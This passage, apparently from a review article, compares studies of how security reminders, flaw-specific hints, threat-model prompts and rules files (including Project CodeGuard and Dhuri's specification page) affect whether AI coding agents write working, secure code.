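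Newer and stronger models show a similar gap. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models. The models could often identify the right defense when asked directly. In several cases, a model described the exact defense in its planning notes but then wrote vulnerable code.

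Kabanov also tested a simple prompt to follow security best practice, which raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure by only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in real repositories. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring the model to first list possible attacks and defenses (a threat model) brought the share of working and secure solutions to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%. These steps made the work four to five times as expensive. Checkmarx, a company that sells application security tools, funded the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

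These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. A general reminder leaves the model to decide what to look for and when, and a brief look may miss the flaw. A threat model makes the search a separate step with a written result. Even with a threat model, about half of the tasks failed, so planning alone does not ensure that the code will include the planned defense.

### BaxBench's three prompts

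*BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and colleagues, tests whether models can write the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. As in the newer benchmark, the researchers test security by attacking the running program.

The experimenters tested each model with three prompts. The first did not mention security, the second added a general reminder to write secure code, and the third named the flaws that could occur in the particular application. The third prompt's addition is an oracle hint, a specific hint that the experimenters know to be right for the task. Developers can't count on having such a hint in ordinary work, because they would have to know in advance which flaws the agent was about to introduce.

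The general reminder helped reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but did not bring a similar benefit to other models, possibly because a reasoning model can use the reminder to examine its plan before it writes any code. The oracle hint made working programs more likely to be secure, but fewer programs worked.

The models date from early 2025 or before. Among those that *SecRepoBench* (Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues, 2025) lists for comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking scored highest on the April 2025 leaderboard, with a functional-and-secure rate of 38.0% without a reminder. One version of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, reached 20.8%. All the agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark ran at their highest available reasoning effort, so the older difference between reasoning and other models is little help in predicting which current agents will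 benefit.

The loss of function may also affect work that has little to do with security. When Wang and colleagues tested models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of general programming problems, a security instruction lowered the share of correct solutions by 4.1% for o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. A rules file usually applies to every task in a project, including those with no security risk, so even a small loss could add up. The four agents in the newer benchmark showed no consistent loss, but all their tasks involved a security flaw. Their reminder also asked them to meet the functional requirements, which may have helped.

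### SecRepoBench and the expert persona

Dilgren and colleagues tested 19 models on 318 tasks from 27 real C and C++ projects. The tasks concern memory flaws, and more than half involve a heap-based buffer overflow, in which the program goes past the end of a block of memory. Each model had to fill a gap in a function. In the main setting, it received five related functions from the same project and had one attempt. The security test then ran the program on an input that had crashed the original vulnerable version.

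The researchers compared four prompts: one with no mention of security, a general reminder, one that named the flaw, and one with instructions for avoiding the flaw in that particular task. The task-specific instructions raised the functional-and-secure rate by an average of only 1.6 points. On SecCodePLT, an older benchmark of self-contained Python functions, the same kind of prompt added 19 points. Neither figure measures the general reminder, but it is unlikely to have helped much more on the tasks where detailed instructions added only 1.6 points.

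The low rate of working code explains part of this result. Without a reminder, the models' code worked on 28.6% of the tasks on average and was also secure on about 17%. Even a prompt that removed every vulnerability from the working code would have raised the share of working and secure solutions by only about 12 points. Many solutions didn't compile, and the models couldn't build the project and correct their mistakes.

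The general reminder that Dilgren and colleagues tested also told the model that it was a security expert, which is an old prompting technique. Because they combined this persona with a request for secure code, their test can't separate the effects of the two. Most of the models they tested came out in 2024 or early 2025. In principle, a persona has the same limits as any other reminder, since calling a model an expert doesn't tell it which folder a server may read. This evidence gives little reason to add an expert persona to a rules file that already asks for secure code.

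### Why the gains differ so much

Unless a reminder makes more programs work, it can only help by making working but vulnerable code secure. GPT-5.6-Sol had such code for 64% of the tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, so a reminder could have raised its share of working and secure solutions by up to 64 percentage points. The actual gain was 21.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, although it had working but vulnerable code for 56% of the tasks. The average model in SecRepoBench could have gained only about 12 points.

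The same reminder will also look effective on a benchmark full of deserialization and path flaws and useless on one dominated by information exposure. But the mix of flaws can't explain the weak result on SecRepoBench. Its tasks concern memory flaws, and the newer agents with a reminder wrote working, secure code for about half of the memory tasks. Those agents were much more capable, and they could build and run the project before submitting their code.

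Kabanov's gains of 1 to 8 points are harder to reconcile with the gains of 15.6 to 21.5 points for three of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested. Both studies used strong models from 2026 and tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Kabanov's repository tasks came from SusVibes, a Python benchmark. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.3% of agents' working solutions on that benchmark were insecure, so there should have been plenty of room to improve. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and either may explain some of the difference.

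The wording may also have mattered. A model can read "follow security best practice" as a call for good habits in general. "Free of any plausible vulnerabilities" sets a condition for the finished code, and an agent trying to meet it has to look for possible attacks. The successful requests in the password studies similarly made secure storage part of the task. This is a guess until someone tests both sentences with the same agents on the same tasks.

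## Guidance that names the flaw or the remedy

A general reminder leaves the agent to work out which flaw threatens the code it is about to write. A specific hint leaves less to work out because it names the flaw, its remedy or both. But the developer who writes the hint has to guess the likely flaw correctly, because a rule about database queries doesn't help with a file upload.

### One rule in five forms

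Suppose an agent is adding a page that lets users download files from an uploads folder. The obvious code takes a file name from the user, joins it to the folder's path and opens the result. But each "../" means "go up one folder", so a user who asks for "../../settings.txt" may receive a file from elsewhere on the server. This flaw is called path traversal, or CWE-22. A developer could write a rule against it in at least five ways.

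| Form | Example | What it gives the agent | What the agent must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the flaw | "Avoid path traversal (CWE-22)." | The type of attack | Which code is exposed and how to protect it |
| State the remedy | "Before opening a file that a user has named, resolve its full path and reject it unless it is inside the uploads folder." | When to act, what to do and which folder is allowed | How to write the check |
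| Show secure code | The Python lines below | A working check | Which other code needs the check and how to adapt it |
| Forbid a pattern | "Never pass a file name from a user straight to open()." | A pattern to recognize | What to write instead |
| List the risks first | "Before writing code, list how an attacker could misuse the feature and how you will stop each attack." | A step to carry out | The flaws and their remedies |

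```python
base = Path("uploads").resolve()
target = (base / name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise PermissionError("outside the uploads folder")
```

Naming the flaw is enough only if the agent knows a sound remedy. A common but weak remedy is to delete every "../" from the file name. An attacker can then send "....//", which becomes "../" when the program deletes the "../" inside it. Stating the remedy avoids this mistake. It also gives the agent the allowed folder, which is specific to the project and can't be worked out from general knowledge.

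A scanner can easily check whether code follows a prohibition, but an agent can obey the prohibition and still write the flaw, for instance by passing the name to a different function that sends files. The instruction to list risks contains no security knowledge, but it can help the agent catch flaws the developer never thought of.

### Naming the flaw for a coding agent

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests what happens when an agent working in a real repository is told the name of the flaw. It has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects and covers 79 types of flaw. For each task, the researchers took the version of a project from just before a known vulnerability was fixed and removed the whole vulnerable feature. An AI agent then wrote a request for the feature that didn't mention security. The agent being tested has to implement the feature, which averaged 175 lines in the original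 projects.

The tests come from the projects' own developers. Five software engineers reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that might have rejected a safe solution just because its design differed from the original fix.

The researchers compared three prompts using SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. All three reminded the agent to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The first added nothing else about security. The second, called self-selection, listed all the flaw types in the benchmark and told the agent to choose the most relevant ones before writing any code. The third, called the oracle hint, told the agent to "pay attention to" the type of flaw that the task tested. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

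| Prompt | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 57.0% (106 tasks) | 11.8% (22) | 21% |
| Reminder and self-selection | 50.0% (93) | 14.5% (27) | 29% |
| Reminder and oracle hint | 55.4% (103) | 15.1% (28) | 27% |

Even the oracle hint, which gave the correct name, added only six working, secure solutions. Some tasks got better and others got worse, so a net gain of five or six out of 186 could easily be chance. Self-selection also reduced the number of working solutions by 13. The researchers suspect that the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements or unusual cases. In their introduction, they say both strategies reduced function by seven points, but the oracle hint reduced it by only 1.6.

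Every SusVibes prompt contained the reminder, so the results can't show what effect it had. Even with this request to avoid common vulnerabilities, 79% of the agent's working solutions were insecure. The reminder's wording was close to that of the "security best practice" prompt, which produced only small gains in Kabanov's tests on tasks from the same benchmark.

The agent's lists under self-selection help explain why naming the flaw did so little. The agent chose 7.2 types per task on average, although a typical task tested only one, and still missed the right type about 42% of the time. When its code worked but was insecure, it had listed the right type in 56% of cases and written the flaw anyway. That share was somewhat higher for secure code, at 67%, which the researchers take as a sign that correct identification helps. With only 27 secure solutions and 66 insecure ones, the difference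 could also be chance.

In a task from Wagtail, a program for managing websites, an agent that knew only the name of the flaw could well choose the wrong defense. The agent had to convert links from a text editor into links on a web page. If a link's address begins with "javascript:", the browser runs the rest as a program when someone clicks the link. This is a form of cross-site scripting, but the usual remedy of converting special characters wouldn't prevent it. The project's fix accepts only safe kinds of address.

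For other flaws, the remedy is almost clear from the name. In aiohttp-session, which keeps users logged in to a website, an agent stored each session's maximum age and creation time but never compared them, so old sessions stayed valid forever. A hint about session expiry would point almost directly to the missing comparison. Both examples come from runs with only the reminder, so they show what a hint would need to supply but not how an agent would respond to it.

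The agent's limited ability was another obstacle. With only the reminder, it produced working, secure code for 15.4% of the tasks that involved one file, but for 3.0% of those that involved more than two. A hint can't help much when the agent struggles to build the feature. Claude 4 Sonnet is much less capable than the best agents of late 2026.

### Asking the model to list the risks first

Self-selection had little effect in SusVibes, but writing a threat model first clearly helped Kabanov's newer models. His prompt asked for defenses as well as attacks, which may matter as much as the better models.

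Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, and they test the code by attacking the running program. Before training any models to write safer code, they tried three prompts on four open-weight reasoning models. The first prompt did not mention security, and the second added a general security reminder. In the third, they told the model to identify possible CWE types, draft the code, then check the draft against them and revise it.

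On CWEval's short programs, the average functional-and-secure rate was 41.4% without a security request, 43.2% with the reminder and 47.1% with the list. The list did better than the reminder for all four models. For QwQ 32B, the strongest of them, the rates were 48.2%, 54.1% and 60.7%. A prompt that named the actual flaws did even better with this model.

On BaxBench's complete web back ends, the three averages were 12.4%, 12.5% and 13.1%. Listing the risks helped with small programs but made little difference to larger ones. The prompt also asked for a review of the draft, which may explain part of the gain on CWEval.

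### Hints that models write for themselves

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a hint useful. The researchers gave eight models, from the small CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4o, 1,513 short Python tasks from three benchmarks. Each model first listed five vulnerabilities that might occur in the task, then wrote the code from a prompt that included its list and an instruction to avoid those flaws. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, checked whether the code contained the flaw that the task targeted. The researchers did not test whether the code worked.

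The share of GPT-4o's programs with the target flaw fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on the benchmark SecCodePLT, from 25.6% to 13.2% on SecurityEval and from 17.1% to 8.7% on CyberSecEval. Most of the other models changed little, and some got worse. GPT-3.5's rate on SecurityEval, for example, rose from 12.4% to 22.3%.

The researchers then separated the tasks by whether the hints named the target flaw. For GPT-4o on SecCodePLT, the rate fell from 14.0% to 0.4% when they did, and from 17.6% to 8.2% when none of the five hints did. Writing any list of risks may have worked partly as a general reminder about security. The study didn't test a plain reminder, so it can't show how much naming the flaw added.

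Relevance mattered most on SecurityEval, where relevant hints lowered the target flaw's rate by an average of 10.8 points and hints that missed the flaw raised it by 3.4. A wrong hint can therefore be worse than none, although these averages come from few tasks. Relevance made almost no difference on CyberSecEval, whose tasks come from real open-source code.

It's sensible to describe a flaw accurately, but the CyberSecEval results provide very little evidence that this makes a difference. The average reduction was 8.6 points for hints that were both relevant and precise, compared with 1.4 for all relevant hints, and the researchers conclude that precision is what prevents flaws in these more realistic tasks. However, the average gives each model equal weight, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote precise hints for only four tasks. Three of its four programs had the target flaw without hints and one had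 it with them, a drop of 50 points. Without this model, the averages are 2.7 points for precise hints and 2.2 for all relevant ones.

### Supplying the hint

Yan and colleagues also gave the models a correct hint in one of two forms. The short form contained only the number and official name of the target flaw. In the longer form, GPT-4o explained how the flaw could arise in that task. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of programs with the target flaw.

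| Benchmark | Model's own five hints | Supplied name | Supplied explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | −2.8 | −3.7 | −4.4 |
| SecurityEval | −1.1 | −5.3 | −7.1 |
| CyberSecEval | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

Supplying the right name helped most on SecurityEval, which covers 69 types of flaw and so leaves more room for wrong guesses. GPT-4o needed the help less. Its own hints lowered its vulnerability rate on SecurityEval by 12.4 points, compared with 15.7 for the supplied name and 17.3 for the explanation. A strong model can apparently recall much of the relevant knowledge itself when prompted to consider security.

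Explaining the flaw worked slightly better than naming it on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the third. This comparison doesn't cleanly test whether stating the remedy helps. The researchers define the longer hint as one that also tells the model how to avoid the flaw, but their procedure for writing it covers only the flaw's name and how it might appear. Their printed example warns that a loop might never end and lists the mistakes that could cause this, but gives no explicit fix. The task-specific instructions that Dilgren and colleagues tested did tell the model how to avoid the flaw, and they helped far more with short Python functions than with real C and C++ projects.

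Using more self-written hints did not help either. The rates barely changed as the number rose from one to ten, and the longest lists sometimes gave slightly worse results.

### Whether injection flaws are easier to prevent

According to Yan and colleagues, good hints work best against injection flaws because the fix is usually a small change in one place, such as converting special characters before displaying a name. They argue that path traversal and access control are harder because the fix may involve several functions or settings. A model may protect one route to a file and leave another open.

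This is a reasonable explanation, but their own results barely support it. They report how often the target flaw remained on SecCodePLT when the hints were relevant and precise. Averaged over the eight models, the rates are:

| Type of flaw | Programs that still had it |
|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 2.3% |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 4.6% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 4.9% |
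| Wrong file permissions (CWE-732) | 4.9% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 5.3% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 5.6% |

Only command injection stands out, and the other two injection flaws were slightly more common than path traversal. GPT-4o had a rate of zero for every type. These rates were measured after the hints, so they don't show how much each type improved. SecCodePLT consists of short functions, so it is poorly suited to studying fixes that involve many parts of a program.

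Wu and colleagues' results with newer agents suggest a different distinction, based on the type of flaw. A general reminder helped with path and file handling but hardly at all with request forgery, perhaps because request forgery more often depends on a policy that the code doesn't reveal. An agent can learn that policy from a rule that states the remedy, but not from the name of the flaw.

### Prompts built from a model's mistakes

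A developer could also let a model make mistakes and write the rules afterwards. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this process and compared the result with three simpler prompts. They began with ordinary-sounding coding requests that led the model to write code with a weakness that Semgrep, another static analysis tool, could detect. An optimizer called GEPA then ran the model on these requests and passed Semgrep's findings to GPT-5.4, which rewrote the system prompt. GEPA repeated this cycle and kept the prompts that led to the fewest findings.

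The test used 250 new requests, ten for each of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness, and each model answered every request ten times. The researchers compared the following prompts:

- **Direct:** a plain request for code.
- **Security-aware:** a request for production code, with the example of turning off debugging output.
- **CWE-aware:** the same request, plus a warning that the researchers would scan the code for CWE weaknesses and an instruction to make it secure.
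- **Optimized:** the system prompt produced by GEPA.

With the CWE-aware prompt, the models still wrote code with a detectable weakness 23% of the time. In 12.7% of cases the code also passed its functional tests, so a developer might well have accepted it. The optimized prompts reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%, depending on the model, and had little effect on whether the code passed its tests.

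Einstein and colleagues describe the CWE-aware prompt as containing information about the weakness under test, but the instruction printed in their appendix doesn't specify one. It resembles a general reminder with a warning about an inspection. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an optimized prompt works better than a hint that correctly identifies the weakness. The 23% figure also isn't an estimate for everyday code, because the researchers selected requests that tend to produce weaknesses.

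A more serious problem is that the researchers used Semgrep both to guide the optimization and to evaluate the result. A prompt could lead a model to avoid the patterns that Semgrep detects while leaving some of the flaws in place, and only exploit tests could rule this out. The researchers also used Semgrep to evaluate code for 203 Python tasks from real coding sessions, where the share of code that passed its tests and had no findings rose by up to 13.5%.

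The two types of vulnerability that did not improve were code injection and missing authentication, where a program fails to check who the user is. The researchers suggest that authentication needs design decisions that a single file can't capture. Here too, the model may need facts about the project. Finding a prompt cost about $150 per model on average, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

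### The claims of 77% and 94.5%

Studies of CWE-specific prompting report much larger reductions. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites an improvement of up to 77% by Aldosari and Aldawsari, who tested three open-source models in four programming languages. It also cites a 94.5% reduction for Mitigation-Aware Chain-of-Thought (MA-CoT), a prompt that combines remedies for the flaws expected in a task with general security rules and advice for the programming language. Surikov warns against comparing such numbers directly because the models, languages, flaws and prompts all differ.

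The 77% is an "up to" figure, so it describes the best result rather than a typical one. The 94.5% comes from LLMSecEval, a collection of 150 short coding requests that MA-CoT's developers used as a second check on their method. Security findings there fell from 73 to 4. On their main set of 200 tasks, findings fell from 92 to 39, a reduction of 57.6%. The 94.5% and 57.6% are relative reductions in what a scanner and expert reviewers found, so they can't be compared with a gain in the functional-and-secure rate.

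The tasks were also self-contained and limited to a single function or file, according to the project's public repository, *Mitigation-Aware Prompt Engineering for Secure Code Generation (MA-CoT)*, by the GitHub user mohsystem. A model writing one function can see all the code that needs protection, but an agent in a large project has to find it first.

The hints also relied on knowing in advance which flaw each task was likely to produce. LLMSecEval labels every request with the type of flaw it is meant to provoke, and MA-CoT adds remedies chosen for the task. This practice goes back at least to *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), whose CWE-specific prompt listed security measures for the flaw that the task targeted. The same study included a prompt for developers who don't know the flaw, which asked for code that prevents the "top security weaknesses listed in CWE".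 According to Yan and colleagues, the CWE-specific prompt ranked second in that study, behind a method in which the model criticizes its own code and then improves it, which requires no advance knowledge of the flaw.

Surikov's own experiment gives an idea of what happens without the label. He used 26 requests from LLMSecEval and a prompt modeled on MA-CoT's, but one Claude model wrote the code, a second run of the same model had to find the flaws, and the first then rewrote the code with advice on those flaws. On average, findings per program fell 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. They fell only 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest initial code. Between 15% and 22% of the rewrites introduced a new type of finding. Because this experiment repaired finished code and used different models, the lower figure can't be attributed entirely to the missing label.

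Kharma, Sabbah and Alkhanafseh (2026), three of MA-CoT's four developers, found that security prompts, including one enriched with CWE information, changed which types of weakness appeared in the code. They concluded that prompting alone does not reliably reduce the overall number of weaknesses. If a prompt replaces one weakness with another, it will look successful in a study that counts only the flaw named in the prompt. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CyberSecEval. Giving the model the name of the target flaw lowered that flaw's rate by 1.6 points but did not change the share of programs with any flaw.

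### When nobody knows which flaw matters

The evidence that specific guidance works better than a general reminder comes mostly from experiments where whoever wrote the prompt already knew the flaw or its remedy. A correct hint clearly helps capable models with short programs. In real repositories, the gain was only 3.3 points in SusVibes and even less in SecRepoBench, both with models that are now old. Wu and colleagues' general reminder produced far larger gains with three agents from 2026. The tasks differ too much to rank the prompts, but a capable agent given a general reminder may well do better than a weak one given a correct hint.

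Researchers are now trying to choose the hint automatically. *SEEK* (2026) describes the key challenge as identifying which flaws a request is likely to lead to. Its system predicts which types of flaw might occur, then looks up related examples of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. If it has no examples of a predicted type, it uses examples of related types.

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) take a similar approach with SecGent, a system that matches the task description to entries in the CWE catalogue and gives the model the relevant text. SecGent outperformed Claude Code with a security-focused prompt by over 6% on code that was both functional and secure. This is encouraging because SecGent wasn't given the likely flaw in advance, but the gain is modest for a system that selects guidance for each task, which a rules file can't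 do. The researchers warn that security guidance can lead a model to remove required behavior or add a defense that doesn't suit the task.

Someone writing a rules file doesn't know the next task but does know the project. A project that handles uploads will repeatedly face the risk of path traversal, so a rule about it will be right for many tasks and irrelevant to the rest. The best rules are probably those that name flaws the project has already had or state local facts, such as which folder users may read from. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested a fixed set of specific rules written before the tasks were chosen.

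For flaws that whoever writes the rules can't foresee, asking the agent to list attacks and defenses is better than naming more flaws. Such a request did better than a plain reminder in both Kabanov's and Wang and colleagues' tests, although the gain on complete web back ends was less than one point. The agent can still leave a flaw off its list, or list it and then write it into the code anyway.

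### Prohibitions and code examples

None of these studies tested whether telling a model what to do works better than telling it what not to do. Yan and colleagues told models to avoid a list of vulnerabilities, while *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* listed protective measures, but those prompts also differed in content. A fair test would give the same information in both wordings, such as "build every database query as a prepared statement" and "never build a database query except as a prepared statement". The more common prohibition, "never build queries by joining strings", leaves out the remedy, so if it did worse, the cause might be the missing information rather than the negative wording.

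The same studies do not directly compare prose with code examples. IOActive's *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (2026) lists examples of secure and insecure code as one way to ask a model for secure code, and the bare request to "write secure code" as another. Comparing those two would not isolate the effect of the format, because the example also supplies a remedy. SEEK's collection includes vulnerable code and its corrected version, while SecGent deliberately uses only text, but the systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which format works better. A simple experiment could test this by giving one group of agents the sentence about resolving the path and another group the four lines of Python, then attacking the code that each group writes.

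## Rules files tested as whole files

A few experiments compare the code that models write with and without a fixed set of security rules. They come closer to testing a whole rules file than tests of single hints, which can't show how the whole file performs, especially if two of its rules conflict.

### Cisco's test of Project CodeGuard

Project CodeGuard is an open-source set of security rules that the networking company Cisco wrote for coding agents. Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* describes a test of 22 of these rules on 2,717 programming prompts. GPT-5 answered each prompt twice as an agent, once with access to the rules and once without. The agent with access could fetch the rules through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, but didn't have them in its context from the start.

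Cisco's team also told the agent with access to check for relevant "coding guidelines" before writing code. The team left out the word "security" because it might have worked as a reminder on its own.

Semgrep, and in some cases CodeQL, then scanned the code. They reported 415 findings in code written without the rules and 264 in code written with them, a 36% reduction. In the table, a clean snippet is one with no findings.

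| Source of prompts | Prompts | Findings, no rules | Findings, with rules | Reduction | Clean snippets, no rules | Clean snippets, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | 39% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 59% | 68.6% | 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 29% | 91.2% | 93.1% |

All three reductions were statistically significant. Over the whole set, the rules raised the share of clean snippets from about 89.6% to 92.5%, or roughly 80 more clean snippets out of 2,717. The 36% reduction looks much bigger than this three-point gain because most of the code was already clean without the rules, and because a single snippet can have several findings. The gain was largest on SecurityEval, where the prompts led to the most findings.

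The scanners are the weakest part of the test. No security expert reviewed the snippets, so nobody knows how many of the 415 findings were real flaws or how many flaws the scanners missed. There were no functional tests either, and one of Bartlett's examples shows why they matter. A prompt asked for code to decode and deserialize data from a web request. Without the rules, the agent used pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when a program loads it. With the rules, it used JSON, which holds only plain data. This removes the flaw, but any existing program that sends pickled data would stop working.

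The test also lacked a neutral control, such as a third agent with the same extra instruction but with tools that return only formatting advice. A fourth agent with a one-sentence security reminder would have shown whether the 22 rules add anything beyond that reminder.

Bartlett works for Cisco, and his team developed CodeGuard, so the company has an interest in a good result. The team also wrote the 680 templates to match the rules. That match can't fully explain the results, because the reduction was even larger on SecurityEval, which university researchers wrote. Cisco released CodeGuard as open source in October 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and CoSAI (2026) announced in February that Cisco had donated the project to the coalition.

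### Security requirements tested with real attacks

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) addresses two of these weaknesses by running both functional and exploit tests. The rules come from a security manual that Farinha wrote. As with CodeGuard, the agent fetches them through MCP. A program matches words in the task to topics such as input validation and returns the requirements for those topics, but no code.

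Farinha first gave Claude Code 59 short Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge. The number of solutions that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance. DualGauge uses a language model to judge the test results, and in two tasks the model marked every security test as passed for code that had not run.

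BaxBench provides stronger evidence because it attacks the running application. Farinha had Claude Opus 4.5 write the benchmark's 28 applications in one run, and had Claude Code, using the newer Opus 4.7, write them in two more runs with different Python frameworks. The table adds the three runs together.

| Out of 84 attempts | No security guidance | Fetched requirements | Oracle hint |
|---|---|---|---|
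| Functional | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| Functional but vulnerable | 22 | 9 | 9 |
| Functional and secure | 51 | 49 | 58 |

The requirements more than halved the number of working but vulnerable applications. On this measure they matched BaxBench's oracle hint, even though they were written without information about which flaws the tests would check. But they also broke so many applications that the developer would have slightly fewer that were both working and secure. In the first run, the secure share of working applications rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), but this was a gain of only one secure application.

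Many of the broken applications were stricter than the tests allowed. In the first run, six applications failed only when the requirements were included, four of them because they were too strict. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used "pass1". Another would not start because the secret key the benchmark supplied was too short. The other two failures were ordinary coding errors.

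Whether strictness counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. Few people would object to longer passwords in a new application, but an application that rejects unexpected fields could lock out existing users. Farinha replaced the test values in the two Claude Code runs with values from published standards. The requirements then did slightly better than no guidance with one framework and equally well with the other. He chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it's weaker evidence than the original counts.

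Strict code also made security harder to measure, because some applications rejected the input that the attacks needed. The exploit tests could not finish for 31 of the 84 attempts with the requirements, compared with 16 without guidance.

The requirements probably worked more as a detailed reminder than as a source of new knowledge. On DualGauge, the agent received only the requirements' names, such as "general validation of external input", and in most sessions it read only part of the answer. The instructions also told it to load security guidance before it began, which was itself a reminder. Farinha did not test BaxBench's general reminder, so we can't tell from his results how much the manual adds to a reminder like that.

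The set also had gaps. None of the 41 requirements the program returned for one application covered search patterns that take a very long time to run. The code failed the test for this flaw with and without the requirements, but passed it with the oracle hint, which named the flaw. Farinha's sample is small, with one attempt per task, and domain experts have not reviewed the manual.

### One page of rules before every prompt

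An agent receives a CLAUDE.md file whole, usually a page or so, whereas it takes only what it needs from large collections like CodeGuard and Farinha's manual. Marri (2026), in *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development*, tested a similar setup to a CLAUDE.md file by building a banking application twice with Claude, once with a list of 15 security principles and once without. Scanners and manual review found 3 flaws with the principles and 11 without. But Marri also checked the code against the principles and had Claude rewrite whatever violated them, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the written rules and the review. Because one developer built one application twice, it's also unclear how much of the difference is chance.

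Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, ran a much better controlled test of a single 267-word page. He calls the page a specification because it describes what must be true of the finished code and leaves out working habits and style. It covers money, dates, passwords, database queries, redirects and file paths. Five models from different companies each did 50 programming tasks from finance, healthcare and insurance, once with the page placed before the task and once without it. They wrote each program in a single answer, without tools. Dhuri published his hypotheses and analysis plan before he generated any code, so he couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterward.

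Nine automatic checkers reported 148 findings without the page and 23 with it. All five models improved. The version with the page had fewer findings in 95 of the 100 pairs of programs that differed.

| Type of task | Programs per condition | Findings without the page | Findings with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60 | 66 | 8 |
| Repeated requests | 60 | 32 | 2 |
| Dates and times | 60 | 31 | 5 |
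| Authentication and access | 70 | 19 | 8 |

Most of the improvement was in correctness and reliability. Typical flaws were storing money in a number format that introduces rounding errors and charging a customer twice when a payment request is repeated. These mistakes can be expensive, but attackers don't usually exploit them. Authentication and access, the group closest to what people mean by security, accounted for only 11 of the 125 findings that disappeared. Dhuri suggests that models already avoid the best-known security flaws without being told, so the page had fewer of them to prevent.

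Because Dhuri wrote both the page and the checkers, he also ran Bandit, an independent Python security scanner. Its count of medium or severe findings fell from 53 to 11, with a drop for every model. The models are therefore unlikely to have merely learned to satisfy Dhuri's own checkers, although Bandit is still a static analysis tool.

The effect was smallest for GPT-5.6-Sol, which had the fewest findings without the page. Its findings fell from 12 to 4, compared with 40 to 6 for Claude Sonnet 5. A fixed page may mostly supply practices that a particular model doesn't already follow. If so, it will become less useful as models improve.

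Dhuri acknowledges that he included neither a neutral page of the same length nor functional tests. Two tasks suggest that the page's content matters. Their descriptions already emphasized time zones, and none of the five models made a time zone mistake in either condition. If extra text alone improved the code, it might have helped on these tasks too, but there were no mistakes to prevent, so they can't show whether the content matters.

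### The same page as a rules file

In a second study, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) turned the page into a 278-word rules file and tested it with four coding agents. He again registered his hypotheses in advance, and this time he added functional tests and a 280-word neutral file with no checkable rules. In a third condition, the agents had no file.

Dhuri built 20 small web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. An agent had to make three successive changes to each application, and Dhuri then ran functional tests that the agent couldn't see. Claude Code worked on all 20 applications, while Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked mainly on the first 12.

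The findings below come from the finished applications. Dhuri read every finding from his own checkers without knowing which condition it came from.

| | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Findings from Dhuri's checkers | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Genuine flaws among them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bandit findings | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Semgrep findings | 13 | 7 | 17 |
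| Hidden functional tests passed | 98.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% |

All 31 findings from the checkers were false alarms. In a typical one, a checker flagged a harmless comparison of two payment numbers as a comparison of inexact amounts of money. The agents wrote no real flaws of these kinds in any condition, so the study can't show whether the file would have prevented flaws on tasks where agents do make them.

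All three tools reported fewer findings with the rules file than without it, and Dhuri's checkers and Semgrep reported about half as many. A study that relied on scanners might have concluded that the file nearly halved the number of vulnerabilities, but none of the checkers' findings were genuine flaws. In the single-answer study, however, Dhuri examined a sample of 18 findings from his checkers and judged all of them genuine. The same kind of checker can thus be reliable on code with many flaws and useless on code with almost none, where only false alarms remain. This is a good reason to be cautious about Cisco's result, since about 90% of its snippets were clean without the rules and nobody checked the findings in the rest.

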